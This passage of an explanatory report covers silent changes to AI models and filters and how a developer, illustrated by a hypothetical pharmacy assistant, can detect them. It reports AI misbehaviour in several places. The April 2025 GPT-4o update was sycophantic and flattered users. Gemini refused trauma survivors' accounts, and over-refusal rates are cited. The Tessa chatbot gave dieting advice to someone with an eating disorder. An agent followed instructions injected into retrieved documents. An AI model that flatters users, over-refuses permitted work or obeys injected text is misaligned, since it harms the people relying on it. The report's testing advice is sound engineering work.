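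Other comparisons found smaller changes, and not always towards more refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals vary less between generations of one model family than between families. On a test built from statements about minority groups, false refusals rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models almost never produced harmful answers. That difference is small compared with, for example, the gap between Claude and Mistral in RefusalBench, but it still means 30% more false refusals, which a pharmacy's customers would notice. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases of four families. By default, the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more. Claude therefore became less likely to refuse in one study and more likely in another, so a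 developer needs results on requests like its own customers' to know which applies.

Updates can also make an application safer without any work from its developer. Retraining like GPT-5-Mini's, which made the model more likely to follow developers' instructions when users' instructions conflict with them, would make the pharmacy's model follow its rules more reliably. A developer who stays on an old snapshot to avoid unexpected changes also keeps that snapshot's weaknesses.

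### Changes under a fixed name

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found a change by accident while testing a dated GPT-4o snapshot on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On March 5, 2026, 30% of 1,000 answers were in favor of pulling the lever. Nine days later, with the same snapshot, prompt and settings, 14% of 100 answers were. Sampling error is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

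Refusals seem to have changed too. An earlier study with the same snapshot and prompt had recorded refusals in 1.7% of answers. Himmelreich recorded 13.7% on March 5 and 21% on March 14, although the last increase could be chance, with only 100 answers. A change to OpenAI's safety filters or some other change to its servers could explain the results. Himmelreich did not record the system fingerprint, which might have helped to narrow down the cause.

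The wording of the question made a large difference. GPT-4o often refused or avoided answering "Should I pull the lever?", but it said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. Many of the pharmacy's customers also ask "Should I" questions, such as "Should I take two more?", so they may be among the first to get different answers when something changes.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar shift in a Claude model. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but one measure of the model's bias towards yes or no halved between two rounds of testing. A closely related measure stayed exactly the same, so averaging the two could have hidden the change. The model also reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in all runs in a later configuration.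 The weights may well have stayed the same while something in the serving software changed how the model used them.

Some apparent declines have nothing to do with the provider. In flu season, more customers ask about combining paracetamol with cold remedies, and the pharmacy's refusal rate may rise because the questions are different. Other apparent declines are due to chance. *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education* tested three systems over 72 days in 2025 on questions about ear tubes for children. Two showed no trend in how well they followed medical guidelines, while ChatGPT 4o declined by an estimated 5.8 percentage points (p = .024). But if none of three systems changes, the probability that at least one of them shows a trend this strong is 1 − 0.976³, or about 7%. The decline may be real, but this evidence is too weak to justify rebuilding an application.

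### The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a clearly more sycophantic one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

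The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training reward, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the good results. It decided to release the update, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which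 took about a day. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run on the old model, the new model, the new model with an emergency prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

OpenAI's account is about ChatGPT and documents no harm to an application built by another company. But other developers' tests could easily have the same gap. A model that becomes sycophantic may refuse the same requests as before, so refusal rates would not reveal the change. Suppose a customer writes, "Ten tablets a day is fine if the pain is really bad, isn't it?" A test that counts refusals of openly harmful requests wouldn't include this question, and if the model answered "Yes", the customer might give it a thumbs-up.

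### Three bugs on Anthropic's servers

Developers received faulty answers from Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three separate bugs.

| Bug | What happened | Models | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, from August 5 | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for extremely long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's cloud |
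| Corrupted output, from August 25 | Servers sometimes favoured tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Share not given; Anthropic's own platform only |
| Compiler bug, from August 25 | Servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Share not given; Anthropic's own platform only |

The misrouting affected some people more severely than the 16% figure suggests, because after one request went to the wrong server, that user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Others noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

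Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had tried changes on small groups first. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic closed the incident on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared, according to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page on its status site.

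The postmortem describes worse answers but mentions no effect on refusals or safety filters. The danger for a medical application is a plausible inference. When the pharmacy's model writes "no more than" before the daily limit, the most probable next token should be the number on the leaflet. If the server drops that token, the model has to pick another. An output filter that compares every dose with the leaflet would catch the error whatever its cause.

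### Fewer medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou counted how often models' outputs included a disclaimer that the model is not a medical professional. They gave 500 medical questions to language models and 1,500 medical images to models that can interpret them, three times each. For the questions, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the outputs of models from 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

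The researchers tested all the models between February and April 2025 and sorted them by release year, rather than following any application from 2022 to 2025. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the figure for 2025 is the average of four. Disclaimer rates also differed widely among models released in the same year. Of the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

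The results for images are closer to what a developer would experience during an update. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o gave disclaimers for 11.7% of mammograms, the August snapshot for 1.7% and the November snapshot for none. An application that used the alias and relied on the model to add the disclaimer could have lost it within six months. The disclaimer rate for medication questions changed much less, because even the model from 2022 gave a disclaimer in only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 80.7% of answers about mental health.

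It is unclear how much safety the missing disclaimers provided. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement that the model isn't a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, highly urgent questions almost always led to explicit or urgent referrals. The same study says the evidence on whether disclaimers change people's behaviour is inconclusive. Some research found little effect, and some found that people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional.

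Later studies don't show a general disappearance of disclaimers either. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek gave disclaimers in all 25 of their answers to written questions, although ChatGPT 5 and Claude gave none when the questions involved images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o gave them in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Both studies used different questions and definitions of a disclaimer from Sharma and colleagues, so their figures can't simply be added to the earlier trend.

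The prompt may matter more than the model version. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which covers the childhood illness Kawasaki disease, counted disclaimers and advice to see a professional. GPT-4o included one of these in 1.3% of its answers under one style of prompt and in around 70% under another. If the pharmacy wants every answer to end with a line about asking a pharmacist, its own code can add that line so that model updates can't remove it.

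### Two applications that failed their users

Reports of harm to the users of particular applications are rarer. One comes from Jack Darcy, an Australian software developer whose platform helped survivors of rape and other trauma write accounts for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. A forum post by the app's developers, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, complains that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused survivors' accounts or answered with empty stock phrases, even with every adjustable filter turned off. Darcy noticed the problem after Google released the model's May 2025 version, according to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*. Therapists and support workers who had begun to use the tool demanded explanations.

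The post includes no refusal rates or before-and-after transcripts, so the developers' account is the only evidence of how large the change was. It is also unclear whether they chose the new version or Google moved them to it by redirecting the March version. Other developers replied that Google offers previews for testing, not for public services. That is a fair criticism of building a service for trauma survivors on a preview, but the refusals were no less harmful to the people who got them.

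The case of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is much better documented. A team that included the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built it with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Their version could only give responses that people had written in advance, because the team did not think AI was ready for these patients. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers, as Michigan Public reported in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

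In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa soon told her how to lose one to two pounds a week with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice can worsen an eating disorder, but it appears in many diet books and would probably pass a general safety test. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Less than a week earlier, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA had announced its plan to replace its human helpline staff with Tessa, though it later said that these were two separate decisions.

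Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the new feature, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Generative AI doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In October 2022, Tessa had told the head of another eating-disorder charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws attributed that advice to prewritten text, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. The advice was removed quickly after the complaint, so an unseen change could also make Tessa safer. Still, Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had tested a chatbot that could give only prewritten answers, and Cass had been running a different one for months by the time Maxwell tried Tessa.

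## How can a developer notice a change and limit the damage?

The pharmacy can't stop its provider from changing a model or a filter, so, like Tessa's designers, it could end up with test results for a chatbot that its customers no longer use. But it can test often enough to notice a change, and it can build the assistant so that a bad answer from the model doesn't necessarily reach a customer.

### Fixed versions and good records

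The pharmacy should start by naming a snapshot in its requests instead of an alias. Abraham and Bucknall found versioned names at all nine providers they examined, but only five document a name that developers can hold fixed.

Aliases are especially risky on cloud hosts. According to Anthropic, the alias "sonnet" in Claude Code points to Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but to Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic advises companies that use such hosts to fix the versions before they give the tool to their staff, because an alias can move to a model that their accounts haven't enabled.

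The model is only one of the parts that can change, so the pharmacy needs a record of the others too. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommend that companies be able to recover the model version, the prompt version and the retrieved passages behind any answer. For the pharmacy, that could mean the following:

| Part | What the pharmacy can fix | What it logs with each answer |
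|---|---|---|
| Model | A snapshot name | The name it requested, the name in the response and any switch to a substitute |
| System prompt | A numbered version in its own code | The version number |
| Leaflets | A dated copy of the collection | The passages that the search returned |
| Its own filters | A dated version and a threshold | The score, the verdict and whether the filter ran at all |
| Provider's filters and routing | At most a few settings | Any refusal code and the time of the request |

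Prompts and test cases belong in the pharmacy's own files. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for developers and ran their tests on its platform, but scheduled both services to close on November 30, 2026. It told developers to move their prompts into their own code and their tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### Contracts, suites and gates

A provider doesn't specify how its model should behave in a pharmacy, so an ordinary software check has nothing to compare the model with. Chishti and colleagues want the developer to write that specification as a "production contract", a list of requirements with a measurable threshold for each. A test suite groups test cases by the kind of risk they represent. A compatibility gate then compares each group's results with the contract and holds back any update that falls short until someone has reviewed it.

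Their worked example is an assistant that writes code. It has to pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, format its data correctly 100% of the time, and commit no security violations. A contract for the pharmacy might look like this:

| Risk | Example of a test question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or self-harm | "I've had about twenty since lunch" | The emergency number and the helpline come first, every time |
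| Wrong dose | "How many paracetamol tablets are too many?" | Every dose matches the leaflet |
| Prescription medicines | "Which antibiotic should I get for my tooth?" | No recommendation, ever |
| Needless refusals | "Can I take paracetamol with cough syrup?" | More than 95% of harmless questions get an answer |
| Broken code | Any of these | The software recognises every refusal and reads every dose |

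An overall score could hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the suite has 400 cases, and 40 of them mention an overdose. If the assistant mishandles half of those 40 and gets everything else right, it scores 95%. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating whole applications, argues that severe harms should therefore have fixed limits that no gain elsewhere can offset, and that these limits should hold for each affected group. An assistant that handles overdoses well in English but badly in Polish would fail, even if its average score was high.

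Choosing the limits is harder. Chishti and colleagues set theirs by intuition and leave open how it should be done. Abbas and colleagues warn that a company has an incentive to set loose limits, because they make more systems look acceptable. The pharmacists would probably set better limits than the team that wants to launch the assistant.

A gate is also seriously limited because it can only block changes the developer is free to decline. If the provider has already changed a filter, a failed test can't block that change, but the pharmacy can respond by switching to something else.

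### Choosing the test questions

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends testing a mixture of typical cases, edge cases and deliberate attacks. Its edge cases include misspellings, other languages, very short messages and long conversations. The pharmacy could test "paracetmol max", the same question in Polish, and a mention of an overdose in the twentieth message of a chat. Earlier experiments suggest adding cases such as customers who only hint at a plan and harmless questions that make the search return alarming leaflets.

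Each dangerous question also needs a similar but harmless one. "I took twenty an hour ago, can I have a coffee?" should get the helpline, and "I took two an hour ago, can I have a coffee?" should get an answer. With both kinds, the pharmacy can calculate d′ and c to tell whether an update made the assistant better at distinguishing them or just more likely to refuse.

Badagi and colleagues would check old failures first after a model change, because a prompt that fixed a problem in one model may not fix it in the next. They also turn every new incident into a test case. But developers keep adjusting the prompt until it passes these tests, so passing them gradually becomes weaker evidence of how the system will perform with real customers. Abbas and colleagues recommend also testing each update on a fresh set of cases. The pharmacy could take these from last month's questions, after removing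 anything that identifies a customer.

The pharmacy should run all of these cases through the whole application, because layers can affect each other and a component's good average score can hide a bad pattern. Abbas and colleagues describe a router that usually picks a suitable model but sends the most serious requests to the cheapest one.

Ordinary code can check much of the output, including whether the helpline number appears and whether each dose matches the leaflet. These checks cost almost nothing, so Badagi and colleagues run them first. For questions of tone or meaning, developers often use another language model as the grader. OpenAI says that strong graders agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, but warns that graders tend to favour longer answers. That error rate is too high for a requirement of zero failures, so a pharmacist should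 review every reported failure and a sample of the passes. The grading model can also change, which developers can detect by having it regrade the same old answers from time to time.

### How often to repeat each question

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token, but this option is disappearing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the API version of October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Abraham and Bucknall point out that even where the setting works, it doesn't guarantee that the model's name still refers to the same snapshot.

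So the pharmacy has to repeat its questions, and a handful of runs may not be enough. Five runs will usually expose a question that the assistant now mishandles almost every time, but if it mishandles a question one time in ten, it will still pass all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Badagi and colleagues classify a case as a consistent pass if it succeeds in at least 90% of runs, as "flaky" from 50% to 90%, and as a consistent failure below 50%. The 90% threshold may be good enough for a question about cough syrup, but it is far too lenient for overdoses, because one in ten customers who report an overdose could fail to get the helpline.

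Chance can also cause false alarms. Suppose the assistant really answers 97% of harmless questions, and the contract requires more than 95%. On a test of 100 questions, it would fall short about 18% of the time, or more than once a week if the pharmacy tested daily. With 400 questions, the chance drops to about 2%. A pharmacy that can't afford to run 400 should at least repeat a failed test before alerting anyone.

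### Measuring how much has changed

To compare two versions of an application, Abbas and colleagues use the share of requests whose outcome changes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. The developer estimates D from the test set. Suppose the pharmacy's old version refuses 60 of 400 questions. The new version also refuses 60, but it answers eight that the old one refused and refuses eight that the old one answered. The refusal rate is 15% both times, while the estimate of D is 16/400, or 4%. The pharmacists have 16 questions to read, and some of the changes may be improvements.

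D doesn't measure changes within an outcome. If the assistant used to give a limit of eight tablets and now gives ten, D stays at zero because the assistant answered both times. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair D with a check of whether the answers are correct. D also gives every question the same weight, so a mishandled question about an overdose counts no more than a needless refusal to answer one about vitamins.

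Random variation also inflates D. If a model refuses a question with probability p, the outcomes of two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose 50 of the 400 questions are borderline and the model refuses each of them 30% of the time. Then 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so about 21 of the 50 outcomes will differ between two runs, and D will be about 5% without any change to the model. The pharmacy should first measure D between two runs of the old version, and look into an update only if D is clearly above that level.

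### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose the pharmacy runs 300 overdose questions and the assistant handles every one correctly. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. To see why, let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

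(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean results, the limit on the failure rate is 1%. If the pharmacy gets 2,000 questions a day and 1% of them involve a risk of overdose, a 1% failure rate would mean one mishandled customer every five days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean results.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 60 questions five times each produces 300 results, but if the assistant nearly always treats a given question the same way, they provide little more information than 60 trials, and the limit is closer to 5%. New questions are therefore more useful than more repeats for detecting rare failures. The calculation only covers questions like those in the test, so it doesn't account for kinds of question that nobody thought of.

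### Testing when nothing has been deployed

The pharmacy needs to test on a schedule, as well as when it changes something, because the model's behavior can change even when the pharmacy has changed nothing. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but Anthropic may change the router, the safety classifiers and the way the system picks tokens. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause.

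Badagi and colleagues recommend testing at least daily and after any change to the model or the prompt, and investigating any prompt whose score drops by more than 5% within a week. But running all 400 cases five times takes 2,000 requests, as many as the pharmacy's customers send in a day. To send fewer requests, the pharmacy could run the 40 overdose cases every day and the full suite every week. If an update made the assistant mishandle 10% of overdose questions, 40 independent cases would almost certainly reveal the problem on the first day. If it mishandled 1%, the chance of detection would be only a third on any one day but about 94% over a week, provided that the questions vary. Where an API returns log-probabilities, the pharmacy can also track them to decide when to run the full suite early.

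When a test fails twice, the pharmacy should check its own logs before it blames the provider, because someone may have replaced a leaflet. The cause is easier to find if the pharmacy changes only one thing at a time. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing a new model with the old prompt before rewriting the prompt.

### Releasing to a few customers first

Once a model passes the gate, the developer can release it to a small share of customers before everyone else. If the pharmacy picks 5% of its customers, the new model will receive about 100 questions a day. A jump in needless refusals from 2% to 12% should show up within a day or two, as should slow or garbled answers. But only about one question a day will involve a possible overdose, so a week-long trial can't show that the assistant handles overdoses safely. The test suite has to provide that evidence. The pharmacy can also replay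 a sample of real questions to the new model without showing customers the answers.

If something goes wrong, Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt, changing the workflow or switching to a fallback, and then testing again. The previous snapshot is the obvious fallback, but it only works until the provider retires it, and it won't help if the provider's filter has changed. The pharmacy should therefore also have a mode that uses no language model. The website would search the leaflets and show the best match, the emergency number and a way to reach a pharmacist. This mode would be clumsier, but it would keep working even if every provider was down. The pharmacy should switch it on regularly to check that it still works.

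### How long does a fixed snapshot last?

Fixing a snapshot mainly gives the pharmacy time to test newer versions. While it waits, it misses any safety improvements in them, and the snapshot will eventually be retired. How much notice the pharmacy gets depends on where it buys access. The table includes DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other companies' models, and the change log of the Gemini API, where Google announces retirements.

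| Provider or host | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic, on the platforms it operates | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google, Gemini API | About 15 weeks for Gemini 2.0 Flash; none in the change log for Gemini 3.7 Flash | May go to a newer model |
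| DigitalOcean | 14 days, adjustable for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Fail |

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice of the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what its policy appears to promise. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, exactly 60 days later. Anthropic emails customers of its own API but tells those on cloud platforms, where the dates can differ, to check for themselves. A developer can also use code to check OpenAI's list of models for newly added shutdown dates.

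A developer who had fixed the model version at Gemini 3.7 Flash got eight weeks of stability. Google released that model for general use on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may happen again soon. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, seven weeks after that model's release.

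For the pharmacy, a failed request is better than a silent replacement, because its code can switch to the leaflet search when it receives an error. The code should also compare the model named in each response with the one it requested and stop if they differ.

Sixty days is enough for a pharmacy that already has a test suite, but barely enough for one that has to write its first test cases after the retirement notice arrives.

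### Alternatives to depending on one provider

An open-weight model on the pharmacy's own machines changes only when the pharmacy changes it. But the pharmacy loses the provider's classifiers, so it has to supply all the filtering itself. Abbas and colleagues note that a local model can still be dangerous if its documents are out of date. They also warn that a system close to its hardware limits may cut its input short or skip a check to keep up. Heavy demand in flu season could therefore change how the system behaves without the pharmacy noticing.

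A second provider protects mainly against outages and suspensions, such as the loss of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. But the second model needs its own prompt, filter thresholds and test results. The scheduled tests are even more important for the second model than for the first, because hardly any customers use it and nobody would notice if it got worse.

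Rules in ordinary code are the easiest protection to add, and they don't depend on any model. The pharmacy's code can compare doses with the leaflet and keep the emergency number on the page whatever the assistant writes. Abbas and colleagues apply the same idea to actions. They would let an assistant draft a refund explanation but have a separate check decide whether to pay the refund. If the pharmacy's assistant could fill a shopping basket, the checkout code should enforce the limit on packs of paracetamol even if a customer had got the model to ignore it.

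Code works best when the danger is easy to define, such as a number, a purchase or a missing sentence. It can't recognise a customer who hints at wanting to die, and it may miss a dose written in an unexpected way. The pharmacy still needs a model or a person for those cases, as well as the tests.

### Do such tests catch safety failures?

OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells developers to measure constantly because behaviour changes between model snapshots, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* tells them to test every critical feature before moving to a new version. Figures on how many developers do so are hard to find. In *Prompt Regression Testing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes using a dated model version and rerunning five to eight representative inputs. That will catch an application that has plainly broken, but it is nearly useless for detecting rare dangers,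 because eight clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about 31%.

Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* gives the clearest example of a test suite catching a loss of safety, though Zang is an engineer at Promptfoo, which has a product to sell. Zang describes a Promptfoo customer whose agent became less resistant to injected instructions after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, with its resistance falling from 94% to 71%. The failures involved instructions hidden in retrieved documents, which Zang thinks the newer model followed more literally. An output filter, stricter limits on the agent's tools and a new system prompt fixed the problem. The account is plausible, but it covers one customer and doesn't give the number of tests. The customer had also chosen the upgrade, and so knew when to test.

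The independent evidence is even weaker. Chishti and colleagues' small trial mostly found broken formats, and the papers by Abbas and colleagues and by Badagi and colleagues propose methods but report no experiments. Developers' own tests may also miss problems, since OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy and Anthropic's missed the server bugs, even though both companies can spend far more on testing than a pharmacy can.

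To catch failures that nobody anticipated, Badagi and colleagues suggest having people regularly read a representative sample of real outputs, whatever the automatic scores are. If the assistant had started to agree with customers about unsafe doses in 5% of its conversations, a pharmacist who read 50 conversations a week would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of these exchanges in the first week.

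## What must providers disclose, and who is responsible when an application fails?

A pharmacist who finds the assistant agreeing with unsafe doses will want to know what changed. The pharmacy may be able to use its records to rule out its own prompt and leaflets, but only the provider knows whether the model, the provider's filters or the routing changed. Providers publish a great deal about new models but much less about changes to existing ones.

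### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall measured what providers disclose with a scorecard of 29 questions, such as whether a provider's changelog mentions changes to refusals or filters. They scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on documents and API responses that outsiders can check. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). The researchers assessed seven hosts on four separate criteria, and six met three of them.

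| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Leaves outside benchmarking unrestricted in its terms | 3 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 |
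| Lets an outsider match an API response to the safety tests of the model behind it | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 |

The pharmacy can therefore easily find out about a new model, but it will seldom learn from a changelog that an existing model now refuses different questions.

One person assigned the scores and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them, but nobody has measured how closely two independent raters would agree. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check. The scores measure only what providers disclose, so a provider with a low score may test its models carefully but publish little about it.

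### Why nobody can match the tests to the model

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07 through the API, but the system card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced its scores. If the pharmacy reads that GPT-5 scored well on self-harm safety, it can't tell whether that result applies to the model that answers its customers.

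Anthropic comes closest to providing this link. It states in the system card for Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, and the model's name refers to one fixed version. But some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Those figures are cautious estimates of danger, but they don't describe the model on sale. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that they are getting the system it tested.

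Abraham and Bucknall argue that the link is technically possible, because the host Replicate already identifies each deployed model by a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if the files change. Outsiders could calculate the hash of an open-weight model from their own copy, but they would have to trust the provider of a closed model to report its hash honestly, because they have no files to check. A hash of the weights also wouldn't reveal a change to a filter or to the routing. But a regulator with access to the files could disprove a false hash, whereas a family name like "GPT-5" commits the provider to very little.

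### What the contracts allow and promise

Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict or may restrict outsiders from testing the models themselves. Cohere prohibits access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Cohere also has the highest score as a share of the points available to it, so a provider can publish a lot and still limit outside testing.

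In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so Anthropic might not treat a university or a pharmacy the same way. The uncertainty can still deter people who depend on their access. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their retrieval benchmark for a similar reason.

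Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. If notice is required before testing, a provider that learns which account belongs to a tester could send the tester's requests to a better-behaved configuration. A ban on commercial purposes could also exclude developers, who have the strongest practical reason to compare models and publish the results.

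Providers' promises cover only part of the system. Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights fixed doesn't cover its classifiers or router, and OpenAI's notice periods apply to model retirements, not to filter changes. Terms for AI models also generally follow the standard terms for business software, which tend to disclaim most warranties and limit the seller's liability to roughly a year's fees. If the pharmacy pays €1,000 a month under such terms, it could recover at most about €12,000 from the provider, while a customer with permanent liver damage could claim far more from the pharmacy.

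### Which laws apply to a silent change?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" for companies that supply models and for those that supply applications, but here the word still means only the company behind the model. The table gives the position in December 2026. The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the postponements the EU adopted in July 2026.

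| Rule | Start | Who carries the main duty | Effect of a provider's silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 (documentation) | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Provider | It may have to update its documentation |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Providers of the most capable models | A serious enough change requires a new risk assessment |
| AI Act, Article 25 (high-risk applications) | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Developer, with the provider's help | Depends on their contract; the application may need a new assessment |
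| AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Developer | The developer has to restore adequate safeguards |
| California's companion-chatbot law | January 2026 | The company that offers the chatbot | No duty for a separate model provider |
| US rules on medical devices | Already in force | The company that sells the device | That company may need new clearance |

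None of these rules gives every developer a right to advance notice when a provider changes a filter.

### Documentation for developers in the EU

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text, requires providers to give developers up-to-date information about a model's capabilities and limitations. The duty doesn't cover free and open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

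Many providers will use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), commits them to updating their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years. Under the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the Code, providers should also give developers the parts meant for them without waiting for a request.

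This could help the pharmacy understand a new snapshot, but the provider has nothing to update if a stricter filter leaves every entry in the form accurate. The form also doesn't establish that the model in use is the one that was tested. It has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, and the copy published by Dastra, a compliance-software company, gives as examples a secure hash for downloadable models and a web address for a hosted service. However, the provider can later put a different model at the same address.

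The pharmacy can also ask the provider questions. Under the Code, the provider should answer within 14 days if the pharmacy needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, subject to protections for trade secrets. If the assistant receives 20 questions a day about possible overdoses, it would handle about 280 in those 14 days.

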